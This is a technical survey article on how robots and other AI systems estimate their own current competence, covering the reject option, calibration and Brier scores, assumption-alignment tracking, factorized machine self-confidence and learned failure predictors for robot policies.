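# AI systems that track their own current competence and act on it

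## What competence tracking is and how it is measured

Competence tracking means building a machine that keeps a running estimate of how well it can currently do its job and acts on that estimate. A drone flying among trees may score each camera image for the risk that its vision software will misread it, and leave its route when the risk is high. A language model may decline a question it would probably get wrong. Each system has an ability, an estimate of that ability, and a rule that turns the estimate into an action, such as going ahead, taking another route, asking a person, or stopping.

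Several research communities arrived at this idea separately and gave it different names. Roboticists wrote about introspection, proficiency self-assessment and machine self-confidence. Statisticians, and later language model researchers, studied when a classifier should refuse to answer, under names such as reject option, selective prediction and abstention. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2022) collects several dozen measures for robots that assess themselves before, during or after a task. Vocabulary was an obstacle, and in *Self-assessment of Proficiency of Intelligent Systems*, Gautam, Crandall and Goodrich complain of too many conversations in which people talked past each other because they meant different things by "proficient".

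### Competent at what, and under which conditions

Competence here means the probability that a given system meets a stated standard on a given task under present conditions. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) shows why the definition needs all of those parts, using the example of a self-driving truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. If the owner shortens the permitted delivery time, the truck becomes less competent, although the truck has not changed. If the owner replaces the doughnuts with medical supplies, its competence stays the same, because the new cargo makes the drive no harder. Heat that slows the onboard processor lowers competence without changing the task or the standard.

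Researchers disagree about whether hardware is part of the agent. Israelsen and colleagues count only algorithms, models and data as the agent, and treat the machine that runs them as part of its surroundings. Norton and colleagues start from a particular robot with its sensors, actuators and computing resources. The choice is mostly a matter of convention, but a competence assessment has to account for the hardware somehow, since the same software has a different chance of success on a robot with a worn gripper. For a language model, the equivalent conditions are the model version, the tools it can call and the text already in its context.

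The definition also distinguishes competence from average ability. Gautam and colleagues propose prepositions to mark the difference. A system is proficient "at" a goal when the claim concerns one goal, one configuration of the system and one environment. It is proficient "within" a range of configurations and environments for a single goal, "across" several goals in one setting, and "over" a range of goals, configurations and environments together. A benchmark score measures average performance on a range of cases, but a robot about to act needs an estimate for its current case. Suppose a pedestrian detector is right 90% of the time on a test set in which five-sixths of the images show daylight and the rest show night. It could be right on 99% of the daylight images and only 45% of the night ones, so the 90% figure would greatly overstate its competence at night.

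Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Perception*, similarly criticize the standard image datasets used to evaluate robot vision. They argue that good accuracy on these datasets may not carry over to the real world, and that even a robot with a perfect score would be vulnerable to images that no dataset had prepared it for, such as overexposed or motion-blurred ones. The robot needs to know how qualified it is "at that moment" to make a decision.

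Uncertainty about the world is also distinct from competence. A robot can be quite sure that it will fail because the bin weighs more than its arm can lift. The doughnut truck may have little idea where the gang is and still be nearly certain to arrive if the route is short enough. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) uses the analogy of a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a vehicle's position from noisy sensors. The filter also computes the likely size of its error in each position, and in a well-tuned filter those figures match the real errors. This is a narrow kind of self-assessment. Assessing competence also requires judging whether the error is small enough for the task, such as whether knowing the position to within two metres is good enough to get through a particular doorway.

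Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, hold that a robot needs at least three things to judge itself: methods that could in principle do the task, a standard of acceptable performance, and an estimate of its own performance to compare with that standard. A self-assessment is an estimate of a system's competence produced by the system itself or by a component built into it. Confidence is the number the system assigns to its own chance of success, either stated in words or computed from its internals. Most of the research concerns the gap between these estimates and the system's actual competence.

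### From signal to recorded outcome

A competence tracker works in a loop. It estimates the system's competence from a signal, revises the estimate as more signals arrive, makes a decision, and records the outcome to improve later estimates.

The drone that Daftry and colleagues flew through dense forest is a simple case. The signal was recent video from one forward-facing camera. A failure predictor, a learned component that estimates the chance that the system is failing or will fail, gave each frame a score between 0 and 1. When the score passed 0.5, the drone dropped its planned path and moved sideways, up or down for three seconds without turning. The team chose these moves because sudden rotation and poor exposure were known to disrupt the vision software, so moving in another direction without rotating was likely to bring in better images. The predictor kept scoring new frames, and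 the drone resumed normal planning once the images were reliable again.

The outcomes came from earlier flights, on which the team ran a stereo camera, which measures depth more dependably, alongside the single-camera system. Each system judged whether each of a set of candidate flight paths was clear or likely to end in a collision. The failure predictor learned to predict the share of paths on which the two systems agreed. It finished learning before autonomous flight, so the drone did not carry out the last step of its loop while flying autonomously.

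That last step deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it is the only one that brings in evidence from outside the system. Without such evidence, a system can overrate itself, a danger that Israelsen and colleagues compare to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves. A planner that estimates its chances by simulation relies on its own model of the task. In one of their scenarios, high fuel prices lead the motorcycle gang to wait in ambush at places that are hard to escape. A truck that simulates only chases will then choose a poor route and overestimate its chances, because its model leaves out ambushes. Running more simulations with the same model would not reveal either mistake.

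If a robot hands over every task it rates below a 50% chance of success, it records outcomes only for the tasks it accepts. It can't check whether its low ratings were right, so ratings that are too low can go uncorrected indefinitely. To test them, the robot has to attempt some of those tasks, in simulation or under supervision.

### Before, during and after a task

The doughnut truck's dispatcher might want an assessment before the run, to decide whether to send the truck; during the run, after hearing that part of the road network has closed; and afterwards, to decide whether the truck needs new software or hardware. Different evidence is available each time.

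Before a task starts, a system can estimate its competence only from its past record and a model's forecasts. *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2022) describes a neural network that learns from recorded runs how the world responds, then simulates many complete runs of the upcoming task. The share of simulated runs that end in a given outcome is used as the probability of that outcome. The computation required grows with the number and length of the simulations, and errors in the learned model directly affect the estimate.

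During the task, the system can compare what it observes with what it expected. Repeating the full simulation at every step would be slow, so Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, have the system run a fast statistical test on its observations and reassess its competence only when the test detects drift from the model's predictions. An estimate at this stage is useful only if there is still time to act on it, so even an accurate warning may not help if it comes one second before a collision.

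The outcome of a single task is weak evidence about the probability of success. The truck may get through because the gang's motorcycles broke down. Norton and colleagues point out the reverse case, in which a robot's high estimate of its own competence was reasonable but it failed because of circumstances outside its control. Telling luck from competence requires repeated outcomes under similar conditions.

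### From the reject option to competency-aware machines

The oldest formal treatment concerns machines that read print. Worn type and noise in the reading device corrupt characters, and a machine that has to name every character will misname some. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treats this as a problem in statistical decision theory. The designer assigns a weight to each consequence of the machine's decisions, including the decision to reject a character, and looks for the system with the lowest expected loss. Alternatively, the designer fixes the share of rejections and minimises the remaining errors. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives the best rejection rule, which is to reject a character when the probability of its most likely reading falls below a threshold that depends on those weights. It also gives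 a general relation between the error and rejection rates, so an engineer can calculate the error rate from the rejections alone.

Chow's approach requires correct probabilities, which robots working outdoors often lack, sometimes because of a problem in the robot itself. Morris's doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Robotic Introspection for Exploration and Mapping of Subterranean Environments* (2007), dealt with robots sent into mines and tunnels, where they can lose track of their own state because of an unexpected disturbance, failing hardware or software built on a false assumption. Morris added a layer that monitored the robot's computational state and helped choose a response, and tested it in flooded, muddy and smoke-filled passages.

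According to *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021), early work called a perception algorithm "introspective" if it could predict errors in its own output. Later work narrowed the term to algorithms that tie a probability of error to the image region behind each output, so a robot can identify which part of the scene to distrust.

Israelsen and Ahmed define machine self-confidence as a robot's "self-trust" in its ability to accomplish assigned tasks. At first, people supplied the confidence values. In a 2015 system by Hutchins and colleagues, experts assigned them in advance for the scenarios a vehicle might meet. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a symposium on the subject the same year, and the papers listed under AAAI's *Self-Confidence in Autonomous Systems* range from robots picking parts out of bins to adaptive flight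 control. Israelsen, Ahmed and others then replaced the experts' values with separate scores that a planner computes for the parts of its own decision process. Conlon, Acharya and colleagues continued this work in *Competency Self-Assessments for a Learning-based Autonomous Aircraft System* (2025).

The largest single effort was Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML), a programme announced in January 2019 by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)* plan describes three years of research and one of demonstrations, with four contracts worth a total of 20.9 million dollars. Contractors were to give learning systems a memory of the conditions they had encountered, a summary of their own behaviour in a form such as "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly", and a way to report to people in plain terms how well they were likely to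 perform. DARPA's *CAML* page now lists the programme as complete.

DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) illustrates the aim with a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car reports that it tells people from objects with 90% accuracy in such weather, based on more than 1,000 attempts. The other reports 99%, based on fewer than 100. On these figures, the second car is more accurate even allowing for its inexperience, which the example presents as a reason to hesitate. If each attempt counts as one trial, 99 successes in 100 are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate of about 94.5% or higher, while 900 in 1,000 put the first car between roughly 88% and 92%. A better reason to hesitate is that the second car's attempts may not have included rain this heavy or streets this dark. A difference between the conditions in which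 an estimate was fitted and those in which it is used is called distribution shift, and a count of trials does not reveal it.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

There are several ways to grade a system's stated confidence against its recorded outcomes, and they can give conflicting results. For example, suppose three systems each attempt ten tasks and succeed at six. System A states 90% confidence on every task. System B states 80% on the six tasks it goes on to solve and 40% on the four it fails. System C states 60% on every task.

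| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Brier score | 0.33 | 0.088 | 0.24 |

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of success. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and success rate across groups of cases with similar confidence, weighted by group size. System A has a single group, with a gap of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.30. System B stated 80% confidence on six tasks and succeeded at all of them (a gap of 0.2), and stated 40% on four tasks and failed all of them (a gap of 0.4), so its error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.28. By this measure, A and B are about equally bad and C is perfect.

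The calibration error depends on how the tasks are grouped. With all ten of B's tasks in one group, its average confidence is 64% and its success rate is 60%, so the error shrinks to 0.04. Two published calibration errors are therefore comparable only if the cases were grouped in the same way.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a random success received higher confidence than a random failure, with ties counting as half. Six successes and four failures make 24 success-failure pairs. System B gives the success higher confidence in all 24 and scores 1.0. Systems A and C tie on every pair and score 0.5, which is chance level. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so B would still score 1.0 if it halved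 all of them.

*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) predicted whether runs by language-model agents had succeeded, reaching an AUROC of up to 0.95. It compared successful and failed runs of the same task, which makes the result more impressive than the same score on a mixture of trivial and impossible tasks, where a predictor can do well just by recognising which tasks are hard.

The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. System A is off by 0.1 on six tasks and by 0.9 on four, so its score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. System B is off by 0.2 on six and by 0.4 on four, so its score is (6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.16) / 10 = 0.088.

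The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, a score on which a forecaster does best, on average, only by reporting the true probability. If the true chance of success is $p$ and the system states $q$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when $q = p$, so stating the true probability gives the lowest expected score. With $p = 0.6$, stating 60% gives an average score of 0.24 and stating 90% gives 0.33, which are the scores of C and A. Calibration error lacks this property, because a system that could tell its likely successes from its likely failures, as B can, would lower its calibration error to zero by hiding that knowledge and stating 60% every time.

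The measure that matters depends on the decision. Suppose first that the system must decide alone whether to attempt each task, and that it gains 1 point for a success and loses 3 for a failure. It should then attempt a task only when its chance of success is above 75%. System A attempts all ten tasks and scores −6, System B attempts its six good ones and scores 6, and System C attempts nothing. If a failure instead loses 6 points, the cut-off rises to about 86% and System A scores −18. System B now declines everything, including six tasks it would have solved, because it stated 80% confidence in them when it should have stated nearly 100%. Its ranking is still perfect, but it scores 0 when it could have scored 6. Calibration is therefore the measure that matters when a system compares its confidence with a cut-off set by the points at stake.

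Suppose instead that a person has time to take four of the ten tasks. Each system now only has to rank the tasks, without setting a cut-off, so the result depends on discrimination. System B hands over the four tasks it rates lowest and gets the other six right. Systems A and C can do no better than hand over four at random, which leaves 2.4 expected failures among the six they keep. In selective prediction, the share of cases a system handles itself is called coverage, and the error rate among those cases is called selective risk. All three systems have a coverage of 60%, but selective risk is zero for B and 40% for A and C.

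The Brier score suits a third kind of choice, between whole systems or between versions of one system during training, when nobody yet knows which costs or workloads will apply. Because it is a single number, it does not show whether a poor score comes from inflated confidence or from an inability to tell good cases from bad. None of these measures shows how good a system is at the task. A robot that fails at everything and predicts each failure with certainty gets a perfect Brier score of zero because, as Israelsen and colleagues note, the score describes how well the predictions match the outcomes, whatever the outcomes are.

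CAML's contractors had to grade their systems on four points: whether the system had identified every influence on its competence (which the programme called coverage, in a different sense from the one above), whether it knew the effect of each, whether it predicted its performance accurately, and whether it then kept to the level it had stated. Planer and Sierchio (2022), in *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*, report BAE Systems' results for a neural network that estimated distances to obstacles for a simulated car. They generated 80,000 images in conditions such as rain, snow and dusk, and trained the network on half of them. The system found more than 95% of the conditions that affected its competence. They call the accuracy of its performance predictions fidelity and base it on the Brier score. Fidelity was 99% when the system could use its full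 description of the conditions and 80% when it had only a high-level summary of a few combinations. Planer and Sierchio do not explain how they turned Brier scores into percentages, and simulated conditions are cleaner than those on a real road. The drop from 99% to 80% is still informative, because a human operator would have time to read only the short summary.

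## Checking the assumptions behind a robot's methods

Every algorithm that controls a robot relies on assumptions. Mapping software may assume that the camera shows colours correctly, and a motion controller may assume that the robot drives straight when it tries to. In assumption-alignment tracking, which Cao and colleagues developed, the robot continuously tests such assumptions and uses the results to estimate its chance of finishing a task on time. A designer can often check whether an environment is the kind that the software can handle, even though nobody has a good general measure of how difficult an environment is.

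### From a broken assumption to a success probability

One test robot is a simulated vehicle that has to drive through a maze to its charger within a time limit. One algorithm draws a map from each image taken by a camera above the maze, a second plans a path, and a third sends commands to the wheels. The designers first listed what each algorithm assumes. The mapper needs recent images with little noise or distortion, a blue robot, a red charger, and nothing else in those colours. The planner needs a world in which only the robot moves. The controller needs wheels that respond and turn at the expected speed. The list also includes assumptions about outputs, such as that the map stays consistent from one image to the next.

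The designers then wrote a small program, called an alignment checker, for nearly every assumption. In the first version of the system, which Gautam, Whiting and colleagues describe in *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits*, each checker outputs only whether its assumption holds at each time step. Cao and colleagues also use progress checkers, which measure how the task is going, whatever the cause. The maze robot has two, one for its average speed so far and one for the share of the distance it has covered.

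Suppose the camera becomes noisy 60 seconds into a run with a limit of 300 seconds. The noise checker's output changes from 0 (the assumption holds) to 1 (it doesn't). A single reading could be a false alarm, so the robot smooths the output over time:

$$f_t = 0.3\,f_{t-1} + 0.7\,v_t$$

Here $v_t$ is the checker's latest output and $f_t$ is the smoothed value, which rises to 0.7 after one step, 0.91 after two and 0.97 after three. Other checkers often react as well. For example, camera noise frequently set off the wheel checkers, probably because the robot estimates its own movement from the same images.

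The smoothed values and the progress measures together form a list of numbers that describes the robot's present situation. The robot compares this list with those it recorded at many moments in earlier runs, and picks out the most similar ones (15 of them in the maze study). Each past moment comes with a multiplier,

$$\eta = \frac{T - t}{C},$$

where $T$ is the time at which that run ended, $t$ is the moment in question, and $C$ is the remaining time that the planner expected if every assumption held. A multiplier of 2 means that the rest of the run took twice as long as planned.

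Suppose that 70 seconds into the present run, the planner's estimate of the remaining time is 100 seconds. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses five similar past moments instead of 15, with multipliers of 1.2, 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5. These give predicted finishing times of 190, 270, 320, 370 and 420 seconds. Moments more similar to the present one get more weight. If the two that give an arrival within 300 seconds have 35% of the total weight, the robot estimates its chance of success at 35%. Before the noise began, the most similar moments would have come from normal runs with multipliers near 1, and the estimate would have been close to 100%.

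This method considers what happened after similar failures in the past, whereas an ordinary alarm goes off whenever an assumption fails. In one run of a block-arranging task, the room's lighting changed slightly by accident and several checkers reported violations. The robot's competence estimate remained high because the checkers for missing and hidden blocks found no violations and its earlier experience included similar cases. The robot finished the task in just under a minute.

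### Results from three tasks

For the maze study, the team ran 41 simulations in each of four mazes. They combined camera noise or distortion with wheels that drifted to one side or ran at the wrong speed. Two mazes provided the past experience, and the other two were for testing. In every maze, runs with more violations per unit of time took longer, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89.

The second study used a simulated robot on a grid, with limits on its moves and collisions. The robot planned from a model of the grid that could be wrong about the walls, the available moves, the chance that a move goes astray or the rewards. Its past experience came from models with at most one such error, while the test used models with two errors and ran each model 50 times. This is a harder test than repeating familiar conditions, although the errors were of familiar kinds.

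The third robot was a real Sawyer arm that had 300 seconds to arrange nine blocks on a table. The team recorded 30 runs as experience, 10 of them normal and 20 with altered camera settings such as brightness or hue, and then tested the method on another 30 runs with the same split.

In all three studies, the estimates separated successes from failures well by halfway through the allotted time. Alignment checkers did so earlier than progress checkers, most clearly in the maze and block tasks, where the estimates were already informative before the robot moved. The overhead cameras in those tasks show the whole scene at once, whereas the grid robot senses only its immediate surroundings and had to move around before it could detect that its model was wrong.

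### When something changes partway through

Cao and colleagues also describe six runs in which the hardware or the surroundings changed midway. Six runs are too few to support statistical conclusions, but they show how each kind of checker can fail.

One of them is the real counterpart of the noisy-camera example. When the noise began at 60 seconds, the estimate from alignment checkers alone fell immediately. The estimate from progress checkers alone stayed high for a long time, because the robot had made good progress until then. The robot missed its deadline. In the reverse case, the camera was noisy for the first 60 seconds and then recovered. The alignment estimate rose almost at once, while the progress estimate lagged again. This time the robot succeeded.

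In the third maze run, the team damaged the wheels so badly that the robot drove in circles. Drift reached 4.5 on a scale where past runs had not exceeded 2. The checkers detected the violation, but the robot kept predicting success for a substantial time. A search for the most similar past moments always finds some, however little they resemble the present. Here they probably came from runs with mild drift, in which the robot had coped. Checkers that report only "holds" or "fails" would make the problem worse, since slight and severe drift produce the same output.

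On the grid, extra walls appeared after the 15th move. A checker detected the change one step later and the alignment estimate dropped, but it recovered after two steps because the robot was still getting closer to its goal. From about step 29, the robot kept hitting a wall. The designers had written no alignment checker for that, and the alignment estimate did not respond until step 36. A progress checker that counted collisions lowered its own estimate much sooner. Combining both kinds of checker worked best because the combination responded to both the new walls and the collisions.

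The last case is my favourite kind of awkward evidence for any scoring scheme: a prediction that came true for bad reasons.

A person moved each block away whenever the Sawyer arm reached for it, and stopped after 60 seconds. The checker that should have detected this movement malfunctioned, so the alignment estimate stayed high, while the progress estimate fell within 30 to 40 seconds. The robot finished in time once the interference stopped. The alignment estimate therefore matched the final outcome, but it was a poor estimate of the robot's competence during the interference, because the robot would have failed had the interference continued. In the remaining run, the team changed the camera's hue and brightness after 54 seconds. Past runs had included such changes, and all the estimates fell quickly.

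### A second model that judges the first

The damaged wheels point to a missing check, which is whether the robot has any relevant experience to draw on. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, add a second-level assessor. The first level predicts success or failure, whichever it considers more likely, and the second level estimates the probability that this prediction is right. It uses four numbers:

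- the average distance between the present situation and the most similar past ones
- the probability that the first level gave to its own prediction
- the time used so far as a share of the predicted total
- the share of the task that the robot has completed

A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, learns from recorded cases how these numbers relate to correct and incorrect predictions.

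The paper compares this assessor with two standard ways of fixing calibration. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts the first level's probabilities into corrected ones. Isotonic regression does the same with a curve that can take any shape as long as it never slopes downward. The paper also compares the assessor with a first level that received the extra training data directly.

| | Maze AUROC | Blocks AUROC | Maze calibration error | Blocks calibration error |
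|---|---|---|---|---|
| First level | 0.916 | 0.774 | 9.2% | 24.4% |
| First level, extra data | 0.985 | 0.886 | 3.9% | 17.1% |
| Platt scaling | 0.911 | 0.774 | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.918 | 0.774 | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Second level | 0.939 | 0.948 | 0.7% | 2.6% |

The first level's calibration error on the block task is large enough that a robot comparing its confidence with a fixed cut-off would make bad decisions. Both standard methods remove most of this error, but they hardly change the order of the cases, so they cannot improve discrimination much.

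The second level's AUROC, in the last row, measures whether correct predictions received higher confidence than incorrect ones. In the other rows, AUROC measures whether successes received higher probabilities than failures, so the second level's much higher value can't be read as an improvement on theirs. A fairer baseline is a second level that uses only the first level's probability. Its AUROC was barely above chance, at 0.567 in the maze and 0.574 with the blocks, so the other three numbers that the full second level uses improve its AUROC a great deal.

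Much of that gain comes from knowing how far along the task is. The two measures of time and completion alone reached 0.881 and 0.857, and adding the distance to past experience raised these scores to 0.925 and 0.941. The scores may also be too high, because the test cases are individual moments within runs, and the paper does not state whether moments from the same run could appear in both the training and the test data.

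### Scoring the parts of a planner

Factorized machine self-confidence starts from the robot's planner instead of a list of assumptions. Its authors developed it mainly for robots that plan with a Markov decision process. This is a model of the possible situations, the available actions, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and the reward for each step. Solving the model produces a policy, which gives the robot an action for each situation it may meet. Israelsen and colleagues divide the robot's confidence into five factors, each of which answers a question about this process:

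- User intent: does the model describe what the user wants?
- Model and data validity: do the model's predictions match what the robot observes?
- Solver quality: how good is the policy, given the limits on computing time?
- Outcome assessment: will the policy lead to acceptable results?
- Past experience: what can the robot learn from earlier tasks, including those of other robots?

To assess outcomes, the robot simulates many runs under its policy and gives each a score $z$, such as the total reward. The user sets the lowest acceptable score, $z^*$. Let $U$ be the average amount by which runs exceed $z^*$, counting runs that fall short as zero, and let $L$ be the average shortfall, counting the runs that exceed it as zero. In its simplest form the factor is

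$$I_O = \frac{U - L}{U + L},$$

which runs from −1 (every run falls short) to 1 (every run exceeds the standard). If a robot has an even chance of beating the standard by 25 points or missing it by 5, then $U = 12.5$, $L = 2.5$ and $I_O$ is about 0.67.

This number can be the same for robots with different probabilities of success. A robot with a 90% chance of beating the standard by 1 point and a 10% chance of missing it by 9 has $U = L = 0.9$, so it scores 0. A robot with an even chance of beating or missing the standard by 1 point also scores 0. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this kind of ambiguity and describe a variant that counts how often gains and losses occur but ignores their size. With a success probability of $p$, that variant gives $I_O = p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$, so the two robots score 0.8 and 0. The variant measures competence as the probability of meeting a standard, but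 the original is more useful to someone who cares how bad a failure is.

A poor outcome score can mean that the task is hard or that the robot has planned badly. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with an athlete who may be very able and still have no hope of winning from far behind. Solver quality, which corresponds to the athlete's ability, compares the rewards from the robot's policy with those from a slower, more thorough reference planner. Running the reference planner on board would lose the time saved by using a faster one, so a model trained on other tasks predicts how well the reference planner would have done. A solver quality of 1 means that the two planners are equally good, 0 that the robot's is much worse, and 2 that it is much better.

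The 2018 experiments varied how many steps ahead a planner searched. On a road network with 13 intersections, planners that looked 6 to 10 steps ahead did about as well as the reference, which looked 9 ahead. On a network with 45 intersections, planners that looked 7 or 10 steps ahead did far worse than one that looked 25 ahead. A planner that looked only one step ahead scored 0.83 on the larger network, better than those that looked 4 to 19 ahead, probably because those planners detected enough danger to delay and lost points each time they did.

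Only outcome assessment and solver quality have detailed implementations. Conlon and colleagues have used a version of model validity to decide when a robot should reassess itself during a task. User intent and past experience remain proposals, and Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique for establishing whether a model can represent everything the user cares about.

The two working factors seem to help people. Israelsen and Ahmed report a study in which 255 paid online participants decided 40 times whether to send out a delivery truck. Participants who saw one or both scores earned clearly more points than those who saw neither. Their trust in the truck rose less, and they took about as long to decide.

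### The assumptions nobody listed

Israelsen and colleagues raise the main objection to assumption-alignment tracking. A complex robot depends on an enormous number of assumptions, and its designer can write checkers only for the ones they have thought of. Checking them all could take more computing than running the robot's own software. A robot can also go wrong while every assumption holds, for example by finding a loophole in its reward.

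Cao and colleagues accept that a complete list of assumptions may be impossible. They even left out some they knew about, such as the position of the maze camera and the calibration of the Sawyer arm's camera, which is hard to check in real time. Their first response is that progress checkers catch what the list misses, and the grid and block runs support this. However, progress checkers detect problems late. The block robot could tolerate 30 seconds of failed grasps, but a progress checker is little use to a drone if the first sign of trouble is a collision.

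Their second reply is that assumptions overlap, so an unlisted fault will often affect a listed assumption. They tested this in the maze by using subsets of the checkers. Every subset beat chance from the start, and all of them discriminated well after 10% of the task. The sensor checkers alone gave a good balance between accuracy and effort. This support is weaker than it appears, because the team caused every fault by altering the camera or the wheels, and the full list already covered both. A real test of the objection would use faults chosen by people who had not seen the list.

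Self-assessment takes considerable effort to design. The algorithms that drive the maze robot took about 1,100 lines of code, and the self-assessment took more than 2,700. A team could put that effort into making the robot better at its task. Cao and colleagues compare checkers to the tests that programmers write alongside their software, which often lead to better code in less time. They also expect that designers could reuse many checkers if common robotics tools came with lists of their assumptions. Both ideas are plausible, but neither has experimental support yet.

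Factorized self-confidence doesn't need such a list, but the objection still applies, as the example of the doughnut truck whose model leaves out ambushes shows. The factors that should expose this error, model validity and past experience, are among the least developed. Failure predictors that learn from recorded mistakes, like the one on the forest drone, don't require anyone to write down assumptions, but they depend on the recordings containing the relevant mistakes.

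## Predicting failure from sensor data and internal activity

Roboticists use the term "introspective perception" for training a failure predictor to predict the mistakes of a vision or mapping algorithm. Some newer robots run on a single large neural network, and their failure predictors can also use that network's internal activity.

### A second network that learns where the first errs

The forest drone's failure predictor uses the same video as the vision software, but not the software's internal activity. One neural network processes single frames, and another processes motion between frames. A simple model then turns their combined features into the failure score. Most earlier methods examined the software's output instead, for example by treating high variance in its depth estimates as a warning.

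Daftry and colleagues compared the learned predictor with the software's own variance on images from summer and winter flights, using 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They kept continuous stretches of video together so that the test set would not be full of near-copies of training images. They then discarded the images that each method rated least reliable and measured the depth error in the rest. The error was lower with the learned predictor.

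The variance that the software computes for itself reflects only the kinds of error its designers modelled, and a system that is bad at estimating depth can be just as bad at estimating its own uncertainty. With one inaccurate depth estimator, the estimator's uncertainty was hardly better than chance at picking out bad images, while the learned predictor still worked well. The learned predictor can also give its warning before the vision software has processed the image.

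Such a predictor needs thousands of labelled mistakes, and marking depth errors by hand would take far too long. The drone team got its labels from a stereo camera. Rabiee and Biswas (2023), in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, turn this trick into a general method. Let $\hat{x}_t$ be the estimate from the robot's everyday perception algorithm at time $t$, and $\hat{x}'_t$ the estimate from a better sensor that is available only some of the time. The robot treats the better sensor as correct and records the difference,

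$$e_t = \hat{x}_t - \hat{x}'_t,$$

together with the image that produced it. In their example, a robot judges distances with a pair of ordinary cameras and also carries a Kinect, a depth camera that it can use indoors. A network learns to predict from a patch of the ordinary image whether the estimated distance will be about right, too large or too small. The two errors have different consequences, because an overestimate can hide an obstacle and an underestimate can make the robot avoid something that isn't there.

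A company could fit the better sensor, such as an expensive laser scanner, to only a few robots in a fleet and use their data to train predictors for the rest. The reference can also be an algorithm too slow to run during a task, since the robot can compute the labels afterwards.

Rabiee and Biswas also obtain labels from consistency over time. Mapping software follows the same physical point through many images, and its later estimates of the point's position are usually better than its first. The robot projects the improved estimate into an image and measures the distance between that projection and the feature the software had matched to the point. In principle this needs no second sensor, but a wrong map can be consistent with itself. The team therefore used these labels only when the camera's estimated movement agreed with an estimate from a laser scanner.

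The labels come only from places where the reference works. For instance, a Kinect that runs indoors will not produce examples of outdoor glare. The predictor also learns the error pattern of one algorithm, so engineers have to retrain or at least adjust it when they update that algorithm. Like any learned model, it can be wrong about inputs unlike its training data. Rabiee and Biswas respond that the robot can keep collecting labels wherever it operates, which helps only on later visits.

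### What a robot policy's internal features reveal

Many current robots have no separate depth map that engineers could compare with a better sensor. A vision-language-action model takes camera images, an instruction such as "put the carrot in the bowl" and the position of the robot's joints, and outputs a short sequence of movements. The robot carries out the first few, and the model then plans again from new images. Engineers call such a model a policy. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports that these policies succeeded in up to 80 or 90% of runs on tasks from their training, but in 30 to 60% on new tasks.

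Engineers can record whether a whole run succeeded, but no sensor can label a single movement as wrong, because many different movements could lead to success. Engineers can also record the policy's internal features, the thousands of numbers that the network computes at each step to choose an action. SAFE, VLA-FAIL and Progress Probes all use these features to detect failures, but they need different training data.

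SAFE learns from both successes and failures. Gu and colleagues plotted one policy's internal features and found that failing runs moved into the same region even when the tasks were different. In one run, the features entered this region when the robot dropped a pot. If failures on different tasks produce similar features, a single detector could work on many tasks, including ones for which nobody has collected failures.

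The simpler version of SAFE passes the features $e_\tau$ from the policy's last layer through a small network $g$ at each step $\tau$. A function $\sigma$ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1, and the detector adds up the results so far:

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma(g(e_\tau)).$$

Training pushes $s_t$ towards its maximum, $t$, in failed runs and towards 0 in successful ones. Another version replaces the sum with a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step and outputs a score between 0 and 1.

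Both versions treat every step of a failed run as a failure, including the good seconds at the start. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, object that a robot may pick up a carrot correctly and fail only when putting it in a bowl. Their training method requires only that the highest failure score in a failed run exceed the highest in a successful one, and that scores within a failed run be higher after the sharpest jump than before it. This beat the strongest comparable detector by up to 11.7 percentage points in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm. The alarms also came close to the moments that people had marked as the start of the failure, although those marks were not used in training.

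VLA-FAIL needs no failures at all. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, start from the demonstrations that engineers had used to adapt the policy to its tasks. They run these demonstrations through the policy once and store the mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$ of the last-layer features $f_k$ for each position $k$ in the planned sequence of movements. During a run, the detector computes how far the present features are from the stored ones and keeps the largest value:

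$$d_t = \max_k \, (f_k - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma_k^{-1} (f_k - \mu_k).$$

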